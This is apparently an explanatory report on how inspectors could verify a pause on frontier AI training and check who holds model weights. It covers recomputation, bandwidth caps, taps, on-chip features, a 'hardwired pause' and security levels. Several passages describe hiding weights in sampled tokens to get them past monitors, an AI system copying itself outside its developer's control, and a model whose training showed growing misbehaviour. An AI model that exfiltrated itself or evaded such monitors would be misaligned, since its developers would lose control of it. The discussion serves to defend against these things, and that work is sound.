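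Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's training costs would rise by 2 to 10 per cent, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until the middle of 2029. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that earlier methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Much of the saving comes from checking samples instead of proving every operation.

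These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The plan lists 13 unsolved problems, and the riskiest is proving the backward pass of training in the arithmetic that chips use. The first goal is a model with a million weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405,000 times as many. The plan also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models such as DeepSeek-V4 that use only some of their weights for each token. Its designers expect to add these later, but the first version would not cover many current frontier runs.

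Much faster proofs exist, but they verify the result of training, not the process. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that, on artificial benchmark inputs, producing a certificate of a training outcome took 41 to 59 seconds, and an auditor can check it in less than half a second. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a proof of this general kind can show that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor, and the computation it requires does not depend on the number of training steps. This makes the proof fast, but it also makes it useless for enforcing a FLOP cap, because a developer could train for 100 times longer than allowed and still obtain a valid certificate.

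| Work | Largest test | Cost to the developer | Main obstacle to use in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | A full run with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s | About five times slower | They published the data and weights |
| Liu and Sharma | A model with 2 billion weights on two chips | Up to 19 per cent slower | The developer might forge the signing program |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Language-model calculations on artificial inputs | Under a minute to produce the proof, plus preparation | The proof covers the outcome, not the amount of training |
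| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None of the complete system | 2 to 10 per cent, estimated | 13 unsolved problems |

If an agreement came into force soon, recomputation at a trusted site would be the most realistic choice, because it needs no new mathematics and inspectors could begin with existing chips. It could give good evidence about the size of a declared pre-training run, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning and very weak evidence about a change confined to a few updates. Evidence about declared runs also doesn't show whether the developer is training something else on other chips.

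### Does a true record show that the model is safe?

Even a perfect transcript of how a developer made a model does not let people reliably predict how the model will behave. Similarly, Donaghy and colleagues point out that an audit identifies exactly which data went into OPEN-1B but does not remove any bias the model learned from them.

Inspectors could also test the finished model in the trusted data centre, as well as checking its transcript, which would help a little. Shavit suggests measuring the model's abilities, including after some further training, and comparing them with agreed thresholds. These tests would show some of what the model can do, but they could not establish that people could correct or stop it in situations the inspectors had not thought of.

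OpenAI's records of Internal Model 1's training showed growing misbehaviour, but OpenAI noticed it only after the Hugging Face attack. A foreign inspectorate could have confirmed every training step in those records and still approved the run.

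## How could inspectors tell that chips are running an existing model and not training a new one?

A training transcript covers only work that a developer admits was training. But under most pause proposals, nearly all AI chips would keep running existing models, and their owners would tell inspectors that they were doing no forbidden training. Inspectors would have to check that claim even though the same chips can both run and train models.

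A rule that allows no frontier training at all is the simplest to check. In the AI Futures Project's version, companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The group considers this relatively simple to enforce and sees it as a stopgap until governments have measures that would let training resume.

Under *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, owners must switch off their chips if the new international agency cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing. The agency then keeps checking that they stay off. Weak methods for checking what chips are doing would therefore leave ordinary users with less AI to use.

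### What the chips send to one another

During training, each full update that the chips exchange contains one number for every weight in the model. During inference, a group of chips holds a copy of the model, takes in text and produces text. The chips within a group exchange a lot of data while they work on an answer, but different groups need to exchange almost none, because one customer's question doesn't affect the answer to another's.

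A full update to a model with a trillion weights is 2 terabytes (TB), at 2 bytes per weight. A link sized for text might carry 40 kilobytes (KB) a second. Sending the update at that speed would take about 19 months.

Figures for Google suggest that such a slow link would be enough for text. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That is about 6,000 tokens, or around 20 KB, a second for every 100 chips (roughly one server rack). The post suggests a limit of 100 KB a second for each rack, which leaves some room for busy hours.

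| Link | Speed | Time to send one 2 TB update |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network between racks | 400 GB a second | 5 seconds |
| Ordinary copper cable | 100 MB a second | 5.6 hours |
| Suggested limit for a rack | 100 KB a second | 7.6 months |
| Link sized for text | 40 KB a second | 19 months |

Training also requires many updates to the model's weights. OPEN-1B, a small model that Donaghy and colleagues trained in public, needed 80,957. If a trillion-weight model required as many, and its racks could exchange data at only 100 MB a second, the exchanges alone would take more than 50 years.

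This arithmetic holds only if every update crosses the slow link in full. Researchers are working on training that needs less communication, so a speed limit that works today might have to be lowered in a few years. Scher and Thiergart consider progress in distributed training one of the core difficulties for verification.

### Limiting the speed of the links

Inspectors could enforce this difference by changing the cables. Technicians would replace the fast links between racks with ordinary copper and fit simple devices that hold the remaining traffic below the agreed speed. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which the chips within each group of 128 keep fast links to one another but have only a very slow link to everything outside. They think this would need minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the site. Inspectors would not have to see any code, so even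 a secretive company might accept it.

A group of 128 H100s has about 10 TB of memory, enough for several copies of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so the bandwidth limit would not stop people from using large models. It also would not stop a group from training a model by itself. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s would need more than 600 years to do 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap in *A Narrow Path*, but only about seven and a half months to do 10²⁴, the cap in MIRI's draft. Bandwidth limits therefore suit an agreement with a high cap, while under a low cap inspectors would also need smaller groups or other checks.

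Newer inference equipment makes it harder to decide where one group of chips ends. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how chip companies have begun to split inference between two kinds of hardware. One handles prefill, which reads the whole prompt at once and takes a lot of arithmetic. The other handles decode, which produces the answer one token at a time and spends much of that time fetching data from memory. Nvidia's LPX rack uses Nvidia's own general-purpose processors for prefill and, for decode, chips from Groq, whose inference business Nvidia bought. The two kinds have to share intermediate results that are much larger than the text, so a speed limit would have to apply around the whole system. Generating video would also need faster links than generating text.

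Approved models are large files too, and loading one at 100 KB a second could take months, so the owner would need a second, faster channel that accepts only models on an agreed list. A slow outgoing link would also make it harder to send weights out of the building.

### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

Limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips doesn't show inspectors what produced the data. Network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable, could provide some of that information. On a fibre-optic cable, the copying part can be a simple piece of glass that splits the light, so it has no electronics that either side would need to trust.

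The check resembles the recomputation of a training run:

1. The developer declares which model and software its servers run.
2. Taps record what enters and leaves each server.
3. Inspectors pick some of the recorded questions and answers at random.
4. A trusted cluster runs the declared model on the same questions and compares the answers.

If the answers match, the declared model very probably produced them. Repeating an answer takes far less work than repeating a segment of training, so inspectors could check a large sample. The sampling formula for training segments also applies here.

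Rounding differences between chips also limit this check. Current prototypes cannot verify about 1 per cent of the output traffic, according to the Alignment Forum post. The post's author would want that share below 0.01 per cent before trusting this check alone, and knew of no prototype that met that threshold. In a later note, the author was more hopeful, writing that recomputation would probably work and that prototypes of some of the stricter checks were likely within a few months.

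Even if the recorded answers are genuine, the chips could have done other work between requests. Inspectors would also have to estimate how much computing the recorded requests needed, for instance by rerunning them and timing the work, then compare the total with what the servers could have done. The proposed target is to account for more than 95 per cent of the computation or memory. An honest company could easily miss it, because commercial servers have quiet hours and a chip's arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting during decode. Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's best achievable utilisation as an open research problem.

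### Checking the memory

A chip that is training a new model has to keep some of that model's weights in memory, so inspectors could check what the memory holds. At agreed intervals, they would tell the chips to fill their memory with a long string of numbers generated from a starting value. They would then ask randomly chosen chips for pieces of the string. Generating the string takes time, so only a chip that has stored it can answer quickly. Filling the memory leaves no room for a partly trained model, and the owner reloads the approved model afterwards.

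This works only if the string fills almost all of the memory. A rack with 100 chips of 192 GB each has 19.2 TB of memory, and ruling out a leftover file of 1 GB means accounting for all but 0.005 per cent of it. The post suggests that this may be impractical, because inspectors cannot be sure that they know about all the memory in someone else's rack.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to mount a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it may talk to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Researchers call this device a FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting it would be a huge job, because the world has about 20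 million frontier AI chips.

### Sensors and readings from the chips

Sensors can monitor chips without reading any of the data, as in the two experiments with power draw and supply current described earlier. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports a classifier that looks for signs of training in telemetry, the readings that chips already give about their operation. The paper claims the state of the art in robust monitoring of this kind and proposes the classifier to regulators as a minimally invasive option. It would probably suit a domestic regulator better than a rival state, because telemetry normally reaches inspectors through the chip owner's computers.

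Baker and colleagues would use power meters to help estimate how much work a data centre did in total, not to recognise individual jobs. A trusted cluster would check whether the declared jobs are genuine and add up to that total. This approach still needs suitable sensors, servers sealed against tampering, and a good model of how much power each kind of job should use, all of which Baker and colleagues list as future work.

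### Security features inside the chips

Baker and colleagues think features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because these features have direct access to the code and data. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved control software. Confidential Computing keeps a job's data hidden from the rest of the machine and can confirm which code ran. Companies already use both for ordinary cybersecurity. Under an agreement, the same features could ensure that the chip keeps accurate logs or runs only code that both sides have approved.

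Under a treaty, a chip's security features would have to withstand the government of the country where the chip is, not just the hackers that companies ordinarily need protection from. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough for that. Rival countries would also have to trust the chip's maker, and Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip to confirm that its circuits match the published design as an open problem.

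According to the Alignment Forum post, governments might have fairly robust features after two years of work, which is near the low end of the earlier estimates of one to ten years. The range is probably so wide in part because updating existing chips is much quicker than designing new ones that rivals would trust.

A chip that can report forbidden work might also be able to block it, which would give whoever controls the feature power over another country's economy. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

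### Why researchers want to combine the methods

Each of these checks still has a gap, and the gaps differ. Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance on its own, and using several would guard against the failure of any one.

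If three methods each miss a violation 30 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But if all three rely on the same supplier's chip and that chip has a flaw, using three methods may be no better than using one. Baker and colleagues therefore want layers that are largely independent, such as network taps and reports from engineers, because a faulty tap does not affect whether an engineer reports a secret project.

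| Method | What it needs | How soon | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits | New cables and simple limiting devices | Within a year | Uses mostly existing technology |
| Taps and recomputed outputs | Taps on server cables, a trusted cluster | Probably within a year | Prototypes leave about 1 per cent of output unverified |
| Memory checks | Access to the servers, or a secure processor beside each chip | Perhaps a year; under two years to develop the processor | No robust demonstration |
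| Power and other sensors | Meters, sealed servers, a trusted cluster | Uncertain | Experiments on power draw and on a single chip |
| On-chip features | Updated or newly designed chips | From one to ten years | In commercial use, but not secure enough against states |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Legal protection, access to staff, agents | Almost at once | Long used in other fields; effect on AI unclear |

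The one-year estimates for the first three methods come from the Alignment Forum post and are rough, because they are based on about a week of work. Baker and colleagues are confident about all six layers in the long run. They interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their conclusions apply to violations that use thousands of chips for several months. A run at MIRI's limit needs only a few hundred chips, so their confidence does not necessarily extend to it.

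AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for tools that can protect everyone's secrets from hostile states before slowing AI development, though such tools would be useful. It proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages and work logs.

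This is persuasive for the few companies that everyone knows about. An inspector who sits with the engineers and reads their plans would have a good chance of noticing a frontier training run, whatever the power meters show. Such an inspection would be much less useful in a rented data centre that runs other companies' jobs, where nobody on site knows what the customers are computing.

### Inference that an agreement might forbid

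Even a perfect test for training would leave some violations undetected. MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms, and a capable model can do such research using only inference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running automatic classifiers on all of a model's inputs and outputs, including users' prompts and tool calls, to find restricted research. Inference needs relatively few chips, so this would detect such research with high confidence only if nearly every relevant cluster had the classifiers. Scanning users' conversations with AI would also be far more intrusive than measuring the speed of a cable.

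The technical checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. The Alignment Forum post uses 5 per cent as an example of the share of a country's computing power that might stay hidden, and notes that past intelligence estimates of hidden weapons had a median error of 15 per cent. Five per cent of the world's frontier AI chips would be about a million.

The main weakness of the technical checks is that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so the two activities are becoming harder to separate.

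### The hardwired pause

If the world's chips could only do inference, inspectors would have much less need to distinguish it from training. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" based on this idea. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* in Nautilus. They also wrote about it in Mint with an economist colleague at Berkeley.

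The plan has four parts:

1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. Governments find and register the existing chips, and inspectors check that nobody uses them for forbidden training.
3. Factories make inference-only chips instead.
4. As these become plentiful, owners phase out the old chips.

Holliday suggests that the pause might last about ten years. According to the article in Mint, it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. In both accounts, the researchers give the order of the steps but not their dates. The second step would have to start almost immediately, because the existing chips could still be used for training until their owners gave them up.

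An inference-only chip would lack or restrict some operations that training needs. Holliday adds that designers could make the chips run only approved models that had passed safety tests. In the most extreme version, the weights of one model are built permanently into the chip's circuits.

A chip like that already exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip made by the Toronto company Taalas that contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, and draws about 200 watts. These are the company's own measurements, and no independent tests had appeared when AI Central described the chip. V4-Pro has 200 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, so a frontier version would have to spread one model over many chips.

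The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, according to AI Central. Both are bottlenecks in the production of today's training chips, so governments could in principle cut off both and still let factories make chips like the HC1.

Customers have little reason to buy a chip with one model built in while companies keep releasing better ones. A pause would remove that problem, as the researchers point out in Mint. But correcting a serious flaw discovered after millions of chips had left the factory would be expensive. The HC1 has a small amount of ordinary memory for add-on weights that adjust the model, which might be enough for some repairs. Regulators would then have to decide how much adjustment an inference-only chip may allow.

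The chip industry is moving towards specialised inference hardware anyway, but the new systems still include chips that can train models. Nvidia's LPX rack uses general-purpose processors for prefill, as does the system that AMD and Cerebras announced in July 2026. Cerebras's own chips, which handle decode in that system, can also train models. A treaty would need a much stricter definition of inference hardware than the industry uses in its marketing.

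### What the hardwired pause assumes

The researchers assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has paused too. Fithian says the two countries need not like or trust each other. If one of them refused to pause, export restrictions could slow it but probably not stop it.

The plan also depends on the supply of chips remaining concentrated in a few companies and countries. Moving one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the machines depend on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Fithian thinks China has come closest to building the whole supply chain at home but still needs components from abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex.

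*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that someone could find a new way to make chips without enormous factories, though it calls this speculative. A ten-year pause would give someone time to look for one.

The hardest assumption to satisfy at the start is a nearly complete census of existing chips. Fithian expects long paper trails, because AI chips are expensive and American companies report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. This is a good argument for companies that want to save tax, but it applies much less to a government that buys chips for itself and has no reason to declare them.

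Finally, the researchers rely on the fact that the most important violation, training a new frontier model, takes a huge amount of computing. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. At the speed of an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 400 times MIRI's limit. Even fairly rough checks might therefore be enough. If the owner of 100,000 such chips could hide no more than a tenth of the chips' work, repeating Astra's training in secret would take 40 to 60 months. Fithian accepts that the verification tools are still in development and will take time to become reliable, but thinks the size of such a training run makes up for this.

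He is probably right about the first few years, if governments only want to prevent models beyond the current frontier. The margin would shrink as training became more efficient, which is presumably why the researchers make the length of the pause depend on it.

### Objections to the plan

The researchers acknowledge that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for a ten-year agreement, and that inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. They also warn that the companies that own today's best models could become monopolists, since nobody could train a better model. The article in Mint proposes regulating these companies' market power. It also suggests keeping some research going in "scientific preserves" under international control, where scientists could openly use training-capable chips for declared projects.

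At a DealBook panel on advanced AI, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", as reported by Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*. The hardwired pause would partly avoid this problem, because watching a few dozen factories and suppliers is much less intrusive than watching everyone who owns a computer. His objection is stronger for the transition, when governments would have to register millions of chips and monitor what their owners did with them.

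Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes this passage and disagrees. The AI Futures Project thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause soon and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the hardwired pause worked, it would show that a pause is feasible, but Amodei would still think it undesirable.

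Both sides also appeal to the history of nuclear weapons. The researchers behind the hardwired pause find it encouraging enough to make an agreement worth trying. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece from August 2026, points out that four countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect with five recognised nuclear powers. It credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with keeping the number so low. The comparison is a useful warning about determined governments, but it fits less well on supply, because many countries can mine uranium while only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

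## Can anyone verify who holds a model's weights?

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is about 1 terabyte (TB) and fits on one portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors could examine every computer a developer has declared and still not rule out a copy elsewhere. They can check narrower claims: that a file is the one the developer registered, that a monitored server runs it, that a site meets a security standard, and that data can leave the site only slowly. Most of these checks work better against a thief than against an owner who wants to keep a secret copy.

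### Why inspectors cannot count weights like plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have one big advantage, which is that nobody can duplicate the material they guard. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires plants to keep accounts of their plutonium and uranium. Its inspectors measure what is there and calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should end the year with 90 kg. If inspectors find only 82 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which the agency treats as potentially enough for a bomb. The accounts never balance perfectly, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. But any theft reduces the stock by the amount taken.

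Accounts of a model's weights would balance even if the owner had secretly copied them. A developer who starts the year with one copy, makes ten more and hides them still ends the year with one copy where inspectors expect to find it.

Deletion is hard to verify for the same reason. An owner can overwrite a drive while inspectors watch, or fill a server's memory with numbers the inspectors supply. Either would be good evidence that the machine no longer holds the model, but the owner could have copied the file a week earlier. If an agreement ordered a developer to destroy a dangerous model, the other parties would largely have to trust the developer's claim that no copies remained.

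Weights are more like a bomb's design than its plutonium, because they can be copied. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the material, which a state with a stolen design still has to obtain. Someone with stolen weights still needs chips, and this is the main argument for guarding the chips instead. The comparison slightly overstates the case for that approach, because plutonium isn't openly sold, whereas anyone can buy a server that can run some capable models on its own.

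### What a fingerprint can show

A registry of weights would list a hash for each model, the same kind of short fingerprint that Shavit's training logs use. It could also name the owner and the sites allowed to hold a copy. To check a file, an inspector would compute its hash and look for it on the list. A match would show that the file is, for practical purposes, the registered one. Owners could register weights without revealing them, so a registry would be inexpensive and disclose very little.

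Matching hashes are strong evidence that two files contain the same weights, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that neither was copied from the other. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a smuggler could prevent a match by altering one number in a trillion. The hash also changes when engineers store weights with fewer digits to save memory. Inspectors who had both files could compare the numbers directly, and a lightly altered copy would probably still be close to the original, but they would first have to find the copy.

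Inspectors also can't determine from the hash of a stored file which model the chips are running. For that they would need the recorded traffic and repeated answers described earlier. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can check most rules on AI by identifying the models, data and code that a developer used and running the relevant tests on them. A registry would give inspectors something to compare the model with.

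### How well do companies guard their weights?

If inspectors cannot count copies, they can at least check how hard it would be to make one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
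| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies on the company's network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
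| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

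Later assessments put the companies around the middle of the scale. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting companies' internal models, rates frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes the company's strongest models as highly protected against "most attackers", which presumably excludes the most capable states.

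None of these is an independent audit. Thiergart called hers a personal estimate, and Anthropic was describing its own defences. But Anthropic decided to postpone a training run until it could better protect the weights, which suggests that it was not satisfied with those defences either.

Companies also have reasons to stop short of the upper security levels. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, notes that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises its systems, and that heavy spending on security puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate research, but does not commit the company to reaching it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic thinks some commitments make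 sense only if other companies match them. It adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

An agreement could solve that problem by requiring the same security level from everyone. Inspectors could check compliance by visiting a site, examining its equipment and hiring specialists to try to steal the weights, a test that RAND already includes at SL4. The result would apply only to that site, and RAND warns that strong security doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

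Weights are easier to protect than some other things a rival might want. According to a follow-up report from RAND, a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, whereas ideas about algorithms also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. An engineer couldn't memorise a trillion weights the way she could a better training method.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of the weights makes it possible to slow a thief down without catching him. The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

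| Outgoing speed | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 20 MB a second | 14 hours |
| 100 KB a second | 116 days |

A limiting device like those proposed for the links between racks could enforce the cap. It would work the same way against a hacker, a dishonest employee or an AI system trying to copy itself. The last case matters most for loss of control, since a copy on somebody else's computers would be outside its developer's control.

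Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) build a design around this idea in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The document is a first draft from a task force that wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its threat model is an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A company would keep its weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. The computers in an enclave would run only approved code, and hardware would cap how much data could leave. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives.

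This last rule could also help inspectors, because the weights would be shipped on physical drives, each of which can have a serial number, a sender and a recipient. Inspectors could then keep accounts similar to those at a nuclear plant, as long as the weights had never been outside an enclave. The enclave would also have to search people at the door, because someone could avoid any limit on data sent by cable by carrying out a hidden drive.

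Weights are harder to protect at a site that serves customers, and a rule meant to protect them has to cap the rate at which data leaves the whole site. The Alignment Forum post suggests a limit of 100 KB a second for each rack of about 100 chips, to separate training from inference. Under that limit, a site with 1,000 racks could send out 100 MB a second. If every rack sent a different piece of the model, 1 TB of weights could leave in less than three hours.

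But a low cap on the whole site would leave little room for the model's answers. Based on the same post's figures for Google, a site with 100,000 chips would send out about 20 MB of text a second, fast enough to send out the weights in 14 hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output the site has to send. They suggest sending out only results and removing the model's written reasoning first. That suits a laboratory that uses AI for its own research far better than a company with millions of customers.

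A thief can also shrink the file. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the time needed to copy the model out from 116 days to 58, and a thief could take a smaller model, such as DeepSeek's V4-Flash at 142 GB or more, in as little as 16 days. Some experts RAND consulted thought limits on output were incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. They may have had different sites in mind, since the arithmetic supports the first view for an isolated research site and the second for a busy commercial one.

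The isolated network is also controversial. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that early discussions had left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time it thinks powerful AI may exist. Training one model across several sites might become impossible if the sites could exchange updates only on drives. One speculative workaround in the SL5 draft is for couriers to carry the updates daily.

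### Finding weights hidden in ordinary answers

A busy site needs a way to check whether the answers it sends out contain hidden data. At each step, a language model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and a random-number generator then picks one. A hacker who controlled the server could make that choice instead, for example picking "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer could then reconstruct the weights from a huge number of normal-looking answers.

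*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit this. As in the earlier check on inference, a trusted server repeats a random sample of the logged answers. The company also logs the seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, so the server can flag words that the model should not have picked.

The seed determines almost every token in an answer. In their tests, rounding differences between computers left more than one possible token at only about 2 per cent of positions, so a thief who wanted to avoid notice would have to hide the data in those positions. The trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass, which makes checking an answer much faster than generating it.

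Tests of the method used models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights and 500 questions from real conversations. For a model with 30 billion weights, a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long. At a site that sends out about 1 TB of text a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take roughly one day without the check and more than 200 days with it. At the 100,000-chip site, the theft would take about 116 days instead of 14 hours.

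These figures are upper limits, so a real thief would probably get less. But the method protects only against a compromised server. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs and the checking server are trustworthy, and that nobody steals the hardware or finds another way to get data out. A company can try to meet those conditions when defending against hackers, but if it wanted to make a secret copy itself, it would control the logs, the checking server and physical access to the building.

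*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) later tested its own version of the earlier rule as an alarm, with less encouraging results. The alarm often went off when nothing was wrong and missed one type of leak entirely. The paper proposes adding up weak evidence over many answers instead. In its tests, this method caught that leak quickly and raised no false alarms, but a thief who knows the seed and works very slowly can still escape detection. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think the method might slow the theft of a whole model enough to protect it, but it would not protect small secrets. One such secret is an encryption key, which is all a thief would need if he already had an encrypted copy of the weights.

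Slowing the theft of a model's weights may also be less useful under an agreement than it is today. One reason to slow a thief is that a model stolen over many months may be out of date by the time he has all of it. If a treaty stopped the training of better models, the stolen model would still be one of the best in the world.

### Models that are older than the agreement

By the time any custody rule takes effect, the most valuable models will already exist. Their developers may have copied them dozens of times for backups, testing and use in different data centres. Each training run also leaves checkpoints, some nearly as capable as the finished model.

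Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem when South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, having secretly built several bombs. They could compare the uranium it declared with the old operating records of its enrichment plant, because the plant could have produced only a limited amount. A developer's old records might show that a training run took place and how large it was, but they put no upper limit on the number of copies of the weights.

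MIRI's draft agreement allows existing models and bans large new ones, and a registry would still help inspectors tell them apart. If developers had to register hashes of all their large models before a deadline, inspectors could presume that any large model missing from the list was illegal. A developer could not register a placeholder and replace it with a new model later, because the new model would have a different hash. It could, however, register thousands of checkpoints and choose among them later, so the registry would probably need a rule about which ones count.

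The presumption would sometimes be unfair. If a university had stored an old model's weights with fewer digits, its file would match nothing on the list. The university would need a way to show where the file came from, for instance by repeating the conversion in front of an inspector.

### Theft by a state

A cap on training gives states a new reason to steal model weights. A government that cannot train a better model under the cap could still take one from a rival, and theft involves no training run to detect. The SL5 draft assumes that an attacker may spend up to $1 billion, more than ten times the $78 million that RAND cites as the reported training cost of GPT-4. Today's best models cost far more to train than GPT-4 did, so a government would probably consider theft good value.

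If the AI Futures Project is right about how weak American companies' defences are, the parties to an agreement signed soon would have to assume that at least some governments could steal any model they badly wanted. A company might never know its model had been stolen, because it would still have its own copy.

A company's own government may also try to obtain its weights. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state against domestic targets. Such a government may not need to break in, because it could order the company to hand over the files and keep quiet. A foreign inspector checking the company's security would then find no sign of a breach.

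Anthropic suggests that an agreement could make this easier. It recommends that companies set their security against the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime, without having to defend their weights against others inside it. This could save a lot of money, but it assumes that the regime is good at detecting theft by its members, and inspectors would have the least evidence when checking who holds the weights. Until inspectors can detect such theft more reliably, companies would be wise to keep defending against their treaty partners.

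A duty to hand over checkpoints would add to the risk of theft. Under the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a new agency promises "robust security practices", but a spy could find several countries' models in one place. Testing each model at a guarded site in its own country would avoid this, though inspectors would then have to trust the equipment there.

### Weights that anyone can download

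The question of who holds a model's weights has no useful answer if the model is openly published. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, defines an open model as one whose weights anyone can download, run and fine-tune. Once a model's weights are public, RAND notes, protecting particular copies has no value. An accidental leak has the same effect. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

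Custody can still protect the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, which is a rough measure of this gap because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish strong models. The gap would be larger than the estimate if the best Chinese models stayed private, and smaller if someone outside China published a better one.

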